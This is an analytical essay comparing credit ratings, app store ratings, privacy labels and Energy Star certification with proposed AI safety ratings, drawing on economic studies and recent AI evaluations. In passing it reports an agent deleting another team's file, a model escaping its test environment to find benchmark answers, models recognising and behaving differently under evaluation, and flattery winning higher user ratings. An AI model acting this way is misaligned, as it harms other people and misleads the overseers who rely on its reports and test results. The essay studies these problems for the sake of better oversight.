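When many investors rely on one rater, they share its mistakes. Suppose ten insurers each check a bond on their own, and each has a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten trillion. If they all rely on a single rating with the same 5% chance of error, that chance is 5%. On average, 0.5 insurers miss the flaw in both cases, but the shared rating makes it far more likely that all ten suffer large losses at once.

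This is roughly what happened with American mortgages in 2007 and 2008. Banks had pooled mortgages and securities based on them, and sold claims on the payments in slices. Owners of the senior slices were paid first, so they would lose money only if many loans failed together. The ratings of senior slices therefore depended heavily on how likely the raters thought such a mass failure was. Many slices received top grades. When house prices fell across the country, many loans did fail together, and investors who had relied on the same grades lost money at the same time.

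Rules based on ratings can make such a crisis worse. A downgrade raises the capital charge for every insurer that holds the bond, just when its price has fallen and other holders also want to sell. Economists disagree about how often this leads to forced sales, and Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on insurers selling downgraded bonds as mixed.

Even an accurate rating mostly reflects how likely a bond is to default and how much investors would then lose, not whether the default is likely to come in a crisis. Two bonds can have the same expected loss even if one might default at any time and the other mainly in a deep recession, when the rest of an investor's portfolio is also losing value. Becker and Ivashina cite a 2009 study by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, which found that the prices of senior slices before 2008 did not seem to reflect the risk of defaults concentrated in recessions.

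Becker and Ivashina also connect the choice of riskier bonds within a grade to the crisis. Shares in listed insurers lost an average of 46% between June 2008 and February 2009, and the insurers that had bought more bonds with high yields for their grade lost more. Their data cover only company bonds, so they don't show how much of the damage came from badly rated mortgages.

Relying on the same rater could leave AI adopters more exposed to a shared failure than it left bond investors. Those investors still owned different bonds. If a thousand firms choose the top-rated AI model, one weakness that the rater missed can affect all of them, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it at every firm. Steering adopters toward a few highly rated models could therefore reduce everyday failures while making a rare, widespread one more likely.

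### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the crisis, Congress tried to reduce this dependence. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use another standard of creditworthiness. The SEC, for example, took ratings out of its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013 and allowed firms to use their own assessments of credit risk.

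Dodd-Frank applied to federal agencies, but the states regulate insurance. Gschossmann and colleagues report that insurers' capital charges still followed automatically from agency ratings after 2021, with more than three times as many categories as before. Insurers, the largest institutional owners of US corporate bonds, therefore remained tied to ratings more than a decade after the law passed.

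The law also didn't stop fund managers and their clients from writing ratings into contracts. Chen and colleagues expected such private practices to become more important as official rules relied less on ratings. Individual investors could also keep using ratings, as they did in 2010 even though no rule required it. Removing a score from a rule doesn't give anyone a better measure of risk, and a small fund can't easily examine thousands of borrowers itself.

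The reform thus changed federal rules substantially but had much less effect on the wider market. When regulators, funds and borrowers all rely on a score, removing it from one set of rules leaves many other uses of it in place.

### What an AI safety score would need

An AI safety score could have similar force if a gatekeeper imposed a real penalty on models that scored below a threshold. The gatekeeper would not have to be a regulator, as the Lehman indexes showed. A large marketplace could have much the same effect by listing only models above a certain score. The raters described above currently can't ban a low-scoring model or make it more expensive to use, and even FAR.AI's proposed safety floor is voluntary.

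A threshold also requires wide coverage. In early 2005, Moody's and S&P rated over 90% of newly issued corporate bonds. AI raters each choose what to cover, from four products to several dozen models. A rule would have to specify how to treat unrated models. Treating them as unsafe would shut out small developers whose models might be good, while exempting them would give developers with bad models a reason to avoid being tested.

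Bond raters often disagree, but their scales are similar enough that a regulator can take the middle of three grades. AI safety ratings, such as a C+ for company practices, a 4.1% cheating rate and an attacker's cost in dollars, have no common scale. Anyone basing a rule on them would have to choose one rater or invent a way to combine them. The choice matters because whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends on the rater.

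Insurance rules can also match the penalty to the amount at stake, because insurers report what they hold. An insurer with $10 million of BB bonds needs ten times as much capital as one with $1 million. No comparable register shows which AI models a hospital uses, what it lets them do or how many patients depend on them. A rule could still ban a model from prescribing drugs, but it couldn't charge each adopter according to its exposure without much better records.

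A bond's terms are mostly fixed when the borrower issues it, and a missed payment is easy to recognise, so anyone can later check how many BBB bonds defaulted. An AI product can change within weeks, and its old score no longer applies once it does. Harm from AI is also harder to trace to a particular model than a missed payment is to a borrower. Until somebody records which models cause harm, a gatekeeper can't tell whether models just above its threshold cause less harm than those just below it.

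## When users do the rating: app stores

Most app store ratings come from customers, who can give an app one to five stars, whereas bond ratings come from a handful of professional raters. The two main stores, Apple's App Store and Google Play, publish each app's average rating and charts of the most popular apps. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are ranked in the same charts, so many people probably first see an AI model rated in an app store.

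### How a small lead grows

An app near the top of a chart reaches more people. Some of them download it, which helps keep it there. Those users also leave more ratings, and a newcomer may reasonably trust an average of 4.6 from 50,000 people more than the same average from 50.

Suppose two new apps are equally good and 1,000 people a day choose one of them. On the first day, 510 people happen to pick app X and 490 pick app Y. The store puts X at the top, and from then on 60% of people choose the top app. After ten days, X has 5,910 users and Y has 4,090, even though the apps are equally good.

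*The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) used daily data on the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's store. An app's rank affected demand for it the next day, and people were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The effect shrank quickly at lower ranks but still mattered in the top 50.

### Why scores drift towards five stars

The most downloaded apps in the United States had an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, according to *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023). Popular apps ought to be better than most, so a high average doesn't prove that users are too generous. But ratings in other markets suggest growing generosity. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers in five online marketplaces became much more positive over time.

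Better service could explain part of the rise, but *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study by Filippas and Horton, attributed at least 35 to 45% of the increase in one marketplace to buyers applying lower standards. Filippas and colleagues trace this to buyers' reluctance to harm the seller. If most sellers have 4.8 stars, a four-star rating can lose a seller business, so a fairly satisfied buyer gives five. This raises the average until even 4.8 looks poor. Eventually the scores bunch together at the top and no longer separate good sellers from mediocre ones.

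A new feedback system in that marketplace let the researchers test this. Buyers were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. App users may feel less pressure to inflate their ratings, since few have dealt with the developer in person.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify the type of seller correctly more than 95% of the time. However, eBay buyers usually know whether they received what they ordered.

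Low prices can also distort ratings, because people tend to rate value for money. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical study of competition between an established firm and a newcomer, shows that a newcomer with a poor product may charge little at first to collect good ratings. Later customers can't tell whether those ratings reflect the product's quality or its low initial price. An AI developer that gives its model away for a few months might gain good ratings in the same way.

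Some sellers buy their ratings. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. There were many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. After sellers bought reviews, the products' average rating and number of reviews rose, but only for a short time. The researchers used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings, and found that they increased sales substantially.

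These results come from Amazon, and app stores may differ. In *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, Kummer and Schulte (2018) compared ratings with installations for Android apps in 2012 and saw little sign of widespread fake ratings, though they note that developers can buy both ratings and installations. Bought installations are especially useful because they can lift an app into the charts, where real users find it.

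### What users can't see

Even honest, careful users can rate only what they notice. They know whether an app is fast, pleasant and free of crashes, but they usually don't know if it sends their location to an advertising company or stores their password badly.

Suppose an app exposes the private data of one user in a thousand. Its rating won't change if the victims never find out, and even if they all change a five-star rating to one star, the average falls by only 0.004 stars. People who have never installed the app are even less likely to affect its rating. For example, an app that copies a user's address book takes the names and numbers of friends who didn't agree to it and have no occasion to rate the app.

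Users can therefore give a high rating to an app that collects a lot of their data. Bian and colleagues found that apps with higher ratings collected more data, even within the same category. Better apps may have more features that need data, so high ratings don't mean that users like being tracked. But anyone who used the ratings to find an app that collects little data would tend to pick one that collects more.

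Kummer and Schulte found the opposite on Android, where apps that asked for sensitive data had slightly lower ratings. Their result may differ because they compared apps while adjusting for many other features. It may also differ because Android listed the data an app wanted and made users agree before installing it, so users could see these requests and may have marked apps down for them.

### A privacy label below the stars

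In December 2020 Apple began putting privacy labels on the pages of iPhone apps, just below the ratings and reviews. The label shows which of 14 types of data an app collects, such as contact details or location. It also shows whether the developer links the data to the user's identity or uses it to track the user across other companies' apps. A more detailed version gives the purpose, such as advertising or making the app work. Developers had to provide a label the next time they updated their app.

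Developers fill in the labels themselves. Apple requires them to be accurate and up to date, but a label shows only what a developer says it collects. Bian and colleagues found that apps from listed companies declared more data than other equally popular apps. These companies may collect more, or they may report more carefully because the public watches them closely. If they report more carefully, the labels would make honest developers look worse than careless ones.

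To measure the labels' effect, Bian and colleagues compared the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps. Both versions offer much the same service, but at the time only iPhone users saw a label. The sample included 6,344 popular US apps with labels, and developers declared that 60% of these used data for tracking. After the labels appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by an average of 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue fell by 15%.

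The drop was concentrated among apps that collected a lot of data. The quarter of apps that collected the least had no statistically significant fall in downloads. In a smaller sample of 1,284 apps popular in ten countries, those that collected little data seemed to gain downloads, which suggests that some people switched to them instead of going without an app. These estimates are less precise than the main result.

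Downloads fell by 5.9 percentage points less for apps in the top tenth of their category by market share than for other apps. Bian and colleagues think this is because users can't easily replace a very successful app. Labels may therefore have less effect on apps that are already popular.

Another Apple policy may have added to the measured effect. In April 2021, during the study period, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people. This made it harder to aim advertisements for new apps at likely users, which could also have reduced downloads on iPhones. The policy can't explain the start of the decline in December 2020, when many labels appeared.

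*Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022), a preliminary study of Apple's charts, found a much smaller effect. It followed the top 100 apps in each category for 30 days before and after each app's label appeared. Top free apps that disclosed tracking fell by about 0.5% in their category's chart, which is half a place for an app ranked 100th. Disclosing other kinds of data had similar effects, and paid apps showed no significant change.

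Both studies could be right, since a chart only ranks iPhone apps against each other. If labels reduced downloads of every app by 14%, the rankings would stay the same. Garg and Telang also looked only at leading apps, which lost fewer downloads in the larger study. A small fall in rank near the top can also mean a large fall in downloads. The results suggest that the labels deter some people, but the 14% figure is less certain than the sample size implies.

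### Paying with data

Apps that collect more data are often cheaper. Kummer and Schulte examined this trade-off between price and privacy in about 300,000 Android apps. An app could request any of 136 permissions, and they classed 25 of these as sensitive, including access to a user's location, contacts or browsing history. Half of free apps requested at least one sensitive permission, compared with 28% of paid apps.

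Free apps may work differently from paid ones, so the researchers also looked at developers who sold one version of an app and gave another away. In 354 pairs, the descriptions showed no difference in function. The free version often asked for more sensitive permissions than the paid version, which hardly ever asked for more than the free one. Since the paid version worked without the extra data, the developer probably wanted the data to make money.

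Sensitive permissions reduced demand by about 6% after adjusting for price and other features. From this, Kummer and Schulte calculated that the average user would pay at least 2 to 3 euro cents to avoid them, at a time when a paid app cost around €2. Apps with a sensitive permission were priced about 24 cents lower. Both estimates in cents are rough, and the first is a minimum. But if they are close to correct, developers valued the data far more than users valued keeping it private, which would explain why few developers tried to sell privacy.

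People seem to react more to what they experience. *Estimating Demand for Mobile Applications in the New Economy*, a 2014 study by Ghose and Han, found that in-app advertisements had the same effect on an app's revenue as an 8% price rise. Kummer and Schulte's estimates for sensitive permissions correspond to a price rise of 0.9 to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different methods, but users see an advertisement every time it interrupts them and may never notice what happens to their data. Carare's estimate of $4.50 for a top rank is also more than a hundred times the few cents that users would pay for privacy.

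Sensitive permissions deterred people more from health apps than from other apps, and more from apps for adults than from apps suitable for children. They had no clear effect on apps with more than 75,000 installations or on those with an easily accessible privacy policy. Users may have taken popularity, or the mere existence of a policy, as a sign that the app was safe.

Kummer and Schulte could see which apps people accepted with fewer protections, but they had no data on individual users, so they couldn't tell whether those who took the free version were poorer, younger or just less worried about privacy. They suggest that younger users may be less cautious, but they inferred this from the age group an app was suitable for.

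### If users graded AI models

User ratings could help adopters identify AI models that refuse harmless requests, because users notice these refusals at once. Users are poor judges of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the person refused is the one who wanted the help. A fraudster would give the highest rating to a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, and the victims wouldn't get to rate it. If developers competed only for high user ratings, they would have good reason to make their models refuse fewer requests, both harmless and harmful.

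Users may also reward agents that harm other people. The agent in Gray Swan's test freed up space by deleting another team's file, and a user who didn't know about the deletion would probably have given it five stars.

Flattery is harder to detect because the user enjoys it. Suppose a user shows two models a business plan with a serious flaw, and one points out the flaw while the other praises the plan. The user is likely to rate the answers within a minute, but the business may take a year to fail, and the user may then blame the economy rather than the plan.

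This would matter even if users rarely asked for an opinion of their own work. Suppose they do so in 10 of every 100 conversations, giving the honest model three stars and the flatterer five. In the other 90, both models average 4.5. The honest model then averages 4.35 overall and the flatterer 4.55. If most models' ratings are close together, a gap of 0.2 could move the flatterer several places up a chart, and the higher position would bring it more users. Some users value criticism, so the real gap might be smaller or even go the other way. To find out, researchers could ask users to rate the same advice twice, once on the day they receive it and again after they know how it turned out.

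A store could show a safety score beside the stars to cover things that users can't judge. The score would have to come from someone other than the developer, who could leave out failures that users hadn't noticed. Evidence from Apple's labels suggests that such a score could hurt a little-known chatbot with many close substitutes, but might hurt one at the top of the charts much less.

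## How makers and raters respond

An app developer that doesn't like its privacy label can collect less data or only declare less. Makers of other rated products can likewise improve the product or only its score. In the earlier example of models A and B, a modest improvement to the worse model cancelled out the harm from a bad pattern of switching, so how developers respond may matter more than who switches. But developers can also turn away risky customers, design a model around the test or try to influence the rater.

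### Improving the product

A company that cares only about profit has no reason to improve after a bad rating unless the rating drives customers away. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied how heart surgeons in Pennsylvania responded when the state began publishing their patients' death rates. The reports could drive patients away, but they also gave surgeons new information about their own performance. Kolstad found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to the financial incentive.

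AI ratings could similarly make models safer even if few adopters switched, because researchers may not want their model to come last in a public ranking. However, unlike a surgeon, who can take more care without asking anyone, an AI safety team may need approval to delay a launch.

The Future of Life Institute's last two editions give some idea of how developers have responded. The table leaves out Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time in 2026.

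| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
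| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. This doesn't prove that the companies became less safe, because the grading also changed. Six reviewers graded both editions, but two others left and one joined. The institute also added indicators on major incidents and military use, and reviewers may expect more of companies as their models become more capable.

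In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute listed steps that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort". It advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. It also advised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the danger thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable, and repeated much the same advice to all three in July 2026.

Meta, the only company whose score rose, had also published a more detailed safety framework. It might have done so without being graded, since the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

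Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a more concrete change in October 2026 by removing material on cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The released version still did far better than the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

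Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. Attackers could already download that model, so they would gain little from the version Moonshot released, but might have gained something from the uncut one. The cuts also hurt honest users, since security staff need the same skills to find flaws in their own software. Ordinary programmers may have lost little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists the released model at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring exactly how much programmers lost would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

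A published rating probably didn't cause the change. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Moonshot, and Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis launched their ratings more than a month later. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the decision amid growing fears of AI-driven hacking. Government testing may have added to the pressure. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking skills of open models.

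### Choosing the customers

A hospital can lower its death rate by operating on healthier patients. Raters adjust for how ill patients are, but surgeons often know more about a patient than the records show. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this kind of selection after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery. They compared elderly heart-attack patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They included patients who had no surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

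After the reports came out, the share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.1%. The whole increase was among healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before, and fewer of them had an angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery without major surgery. The share of sicker patients readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share readmitted with another heart attack rose by roughly half a point, from 5.5%. The results for deaths were less clear.

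The reports also did some good, because more of the sickest heart-attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But costs rose and sicker patients did worse overall, so Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their conclusion assumes that, without the reports, care in the two states would have followed the trend elsewhere. The researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they compared the two states with only three nearby ones.

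The researchers would have reached a more favourable conclusion if they had looked only at people who had a bypass. Deaths and repeat heart attacks fell in that group because it contained fewer very sick people. An AI rater could be misled in the same way if it counted only the harm done with highly rated models and ignored what users do elsewhere after those models refuse them.

Most AI safety tests give developers no reason to be selective about their customers, because every model gets the same prompts and its score doesn't depend on who uses it. Ratings based on incidents can vary with the users. For example, a chatbot popular with distressed teenagers may appear in more lawsuits than one used by accountants, even if it handles each conversation better. The Future of Life Institute's new indicator on major incidents could therefore reward a company for avoiding vulnerable users, unless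 reviewers account for who its users are.

Developers already turn away some customers for other reasons. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence partnerships, so the Pentagon had alternatives. If a supplier with looser limits takes over the work, Anthropic's record improves but total harm may not fall.

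Individuals can also switch to another model, for example by downloading an open-weight one. According to The Decoder, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. A refusal may therefore delay a patient attacker by only about half a year. However, the estimate compares what the models can do and doesn't show how many users switch after a refusal.

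An AI developer that turns away an attacker may protect the attacker's intended victims, while a hospital that turns away a sick patient only does harm. But developers can't always tell attackers from honest users with similar needs. If a developer refuses to serve a hospital's security team and the team switches to a model that is easier to trick, patients' records may become less safe.

### Designing for the threshold

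Refrigerator makers design their products around the Energy Star requirement. The requirement became stricter in 2004 and again in 2008, when it reached 20% below the legal limit on electricity use. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that refrigerators on the US market during this period formed two clusters, one that only just met the legal limit and one that only just met the Energy Star requirement.

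Few refrigerator models were more efficient than the Energy Star logo required, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had announced a stricter requirement, usually a year ahead. Manufacturers released models that met the new requirement during that year, and dropped those that no longer qualified soon after it took effect. They had good reason to keep up, since certified refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more.

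The requirement thus led to real improvements, but only up to the cut-off. A refrigerator that used 30% less than the legal limit got the same logo as one that used 20% less. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a single cut-off can crowd out higher-quality products. Manufacturers may hold back better designs so that the agency doesn't raise the requirement.

A rater could give AI developers a reason to keep making their models safer by adding a higher grade, publishing exact scores or raising the cut-off regularly. Advance notice is harder to give for AI than for refrigerators, because developers can train their models on test questions published a year ahead. A rater could instead announce the required score and the harms it will test for but keep the questions private, as Gray Swan does.

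Energy Star also had to change how it checked products. For years a manufacturer could certify a refrigerator by sending the agency a list of models that met the requirement. After government investigators found in 2010 that the programme was too lenient, the agency switched to independent testing, though some manufacturers can still submit a list.

A refrigerator that passes an honest electricity test will usually save electricity, but passing a safety test is a less reliable sign that an AI model will cause less harm. Four of the Future of Life Institute's indicators use benchmarks from other groups, and a developer could train its model to do well on any public questions in them. That training could teach the model to refuse similar requests too, or only those with familiar wording. A rater could find out which by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and checking whether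 the score drops.

If a benchmark's answers are public, a model's score can rise without any effort by the developer. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew criticism in August 2026 after it broke out of its test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort a safety score in either direction. The model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

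*SayDo* (2026) tested how safely models control robots and looked for signs that the models suspected they were being tested. Among episodes with hazardous tasks and readable reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of those limited to a single exchange and 6% of those where the model kept acting and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not.

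The suspicion may not have caused the difference. An obviously artificial scenario may also contain an obvious danger, which would make it easier both to recognise as a test and to handle safely. Overall, the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on the outcomes. In one episode the model recognised the simulation and considered refusing, but decided that it was probably supposed to pour the liquid, and did so.

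Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, its effect on DeepSeek's score would depend on how often the model suspected a test. If it did so in a fifth of the episodes and never in real use, the test would show a 36% rate of unsafe behaviour instead of the true 39%. If it did so in four-fifths of the episodes, the measured rate would be 27%.

Raters can't rely on a model's written reasoning to find out how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. A rater who only searched for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware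 of being tested. The question may have prompted some of the recognition, so the 45.5% could overstate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test while working.

Some experiments provide stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a study in which changing a model's internal signals of being in a test also changed its willingness to help with harmful requests. But the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, finds that how well a model detects a test and how much its behaviour changes can differ widely. Raters therefore can't simply deduct a fixed number of points from every model that recognises tests.

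Safety ratings could lead adopters to the wrong model if some models recognise when they are being tested. If model A recognises tests more often than model B and behaves better only during them, A will get the higher score without being safer in use. Adopters who switch to A may then pay more without reducing harm.

### Paying and choosing the rater

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings and can choose which rating agency to hire. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that ratings had recently become too generous because the products being rated had grown more complex. Payment alone could not explain the change, they argued, because issuers had been paying since the 1970s. When products are complex, ratings can end up too high even if every rating agency is honest.

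Suppose a product deserves 60 points, and each rater is equally likely to score it five points too high or five too low. If the seller gets two independent ratings and publishes only the better one, it will publish a 65 three times out of four. The average published score is then 62.5, although neither rater is biased. If the product is simple and the raters' errors are only one point, the average is 60.5. Sellers gain more from shopping for a rating when a product is complex, because raters disagree more about it.

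Competition between raters could make ratings higher and less accurate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that Moody's and S&P's ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults as Fitch became a serious rival. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

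Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. It also finds that stricter regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. How much competition inflates ratings may therefore depend on which rival gains market share and how strictly the agencies are regulated.

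AI developers have less control over their published safety ratings than bond issuers have over their credit ratings. A rater can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one without asking its developer. Developers can still advertise the results they like. For example, Anthropic could quote the Future of Life Institute's index, and OpenAI could quote Gray Swan's cheating benchmark.

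Makers have more influence over outside tests that they commission. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to make sure it doesn't select and pay its outside evaluators in a way that favours it. The institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored.

Raters that don't charge developers may have other interests. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, but both it and Artificial Analysis have worked with Nvidia, which also makes models. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and poor grades help its case. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates worried about advanced AI. Raters with these views may be too harsh, though depending on developers' money could make a rater too lenient.

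Developers charged a fee for ratings may pass it on to their customers. Houde simulated a licence fee for Energy Star and found that buyers would pay almost all of it through higher prices. Fewer people would then buy certified products, which is an argument for funding ratings publicly.

Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. This may explain part of its low score, but not all of it. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models and received a C- for current harms, while Mistral received an F. Mistral also had not published a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights.

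### What it costs to stay silent

Developers can refuse to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but the institute can grade them anyway. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered for the first time in 2025. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and stands to benefit if the survey is seen as influential, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Five companies also answered the next survey, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out, but the institute graded nine companies that time instead of eight.

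Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in one of the index's six domains. If the reviewers weighted everything equally, which they don't have to, a drop from A to F on this indicator would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. That could matter to a company as close to a cut-off as OpenAI, but it is far too small to explain xAI's 0.52-point drop.

A company that doesn't answer the institute's survey could lose more points if reviewers also mark it down for what they can't find out. After xAI stopped answering, its grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its governance grade from D to F. Meta began answering and improved in both domains. However, DeepSeek answered neither survey and lost more points than xAI, so other changes must also affect the grades. The institute could isolate the effect of not answering by having reviewers grade the same company twice,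 once with its survey answers and once without.

### Pledges weakened under grading

Grades had little visible effect on the leading companies' most expensive promise, which was to pause by themselves near dangerous limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped this pledge, although the institute had been grading AI companies since 2024. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI still say they support the option of a pause, but only if leading companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms others can verify.

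The grades hardly punished this retreat. The table shows the four companies' results for safety frameworks, the domain most closely connected with such pledges.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade rose even though the reviewers told it to restore a pledge it had weakened. They also praised its framework for being comparatively detailed and for committing to outside audits, which may have outweighed the weaker pledge. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, whereas a company that pauses alone could lose months of sales and fall behind its rivals.

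The retreat is therefore good evidence that the present grades are too weak to make companies keep an expensive pledge. It is much weaker evidence about a rating that would lose a company a large contract, since none of the four companies faced that penalty. The grades may still have had some effect, because the companies might have weakened their pledges further without them. Researchers could test this by comparing promises that the index counts with equally expensive promises that no rater checks, and seeing which kind companies abandon first.

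## What moves individual users between AI models

Developers would have more reason to care about a poor safety grade if they lost users because of it. Researchers have tested how people choose between AI systems when shown a label, and data companies have tracked which chatbot apps people use after bad news about a developer.

### Choosing from ten AI systems

In the laboratory market mentioned earlier, Erlei and colleagues gave 330 people 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could stay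 with one good system.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the poor ones. A final group of 30 people, all in the market with nine poor systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one.

The accuracy scores had no clear effect on how often people used AI, so the second column of the table combines those who saw the scores with those who saw only names.

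| Poor systems out of ten | Decisions handed to AI | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 60% | 1.2 |
| Six | 48% | 0.8 |
| Nine | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw the scores got more answers right because they avoided more of the poor systems. Someone who rejected every low score would choose from eight systems, one of them poor, if the market had three poor systems, but from four, three of them poor, if it had nine. A system picked at random from those four would be right about 34% of the time, while Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Most participants in the market with nine poor systems would therefore have done better without AI, but they still handed a third of their decisions to it.

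The group with full information almost always avoided the poor systems and got about three more answers right per ten than those who saw only names. But they used AI for only 57.7% of decisions, although they could pick a system that was right nine times out of ten. They may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to decide for themselves. The group had only 30 people, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

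A safety rating could similarly steer existing AI users without attracting many new ones. The rating would help users less if many unsafe models also scored well. But participants in the experiment lost their own bonus if they chose a poor system, and all the systems cost the same, so it doesn't show how people respond to a score that mainly concerns harm to others.

### Paying for a privacy label

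*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would pay for a label. Its 610 participants could choose a standard shopping basket worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35 coins. To use the AI, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller who would then charge them 30 coins more. For comparison, some participants faced the same extra charge through a lottery unrelated to their data.

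When participants knew that the chance of the charge was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the charge came from a leak or the lottery. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% used the AI if the charge came from the lottery, 42% if it came from a leak of their preferences, and 34% if it came from a leak of their age, gender and income. A vague risk of a leak put people off more than a precise one. This suggests that publishing an exact failure rate could make some people with a general worry about AI more willing to use it, even if the rate was no lower than they had feared.

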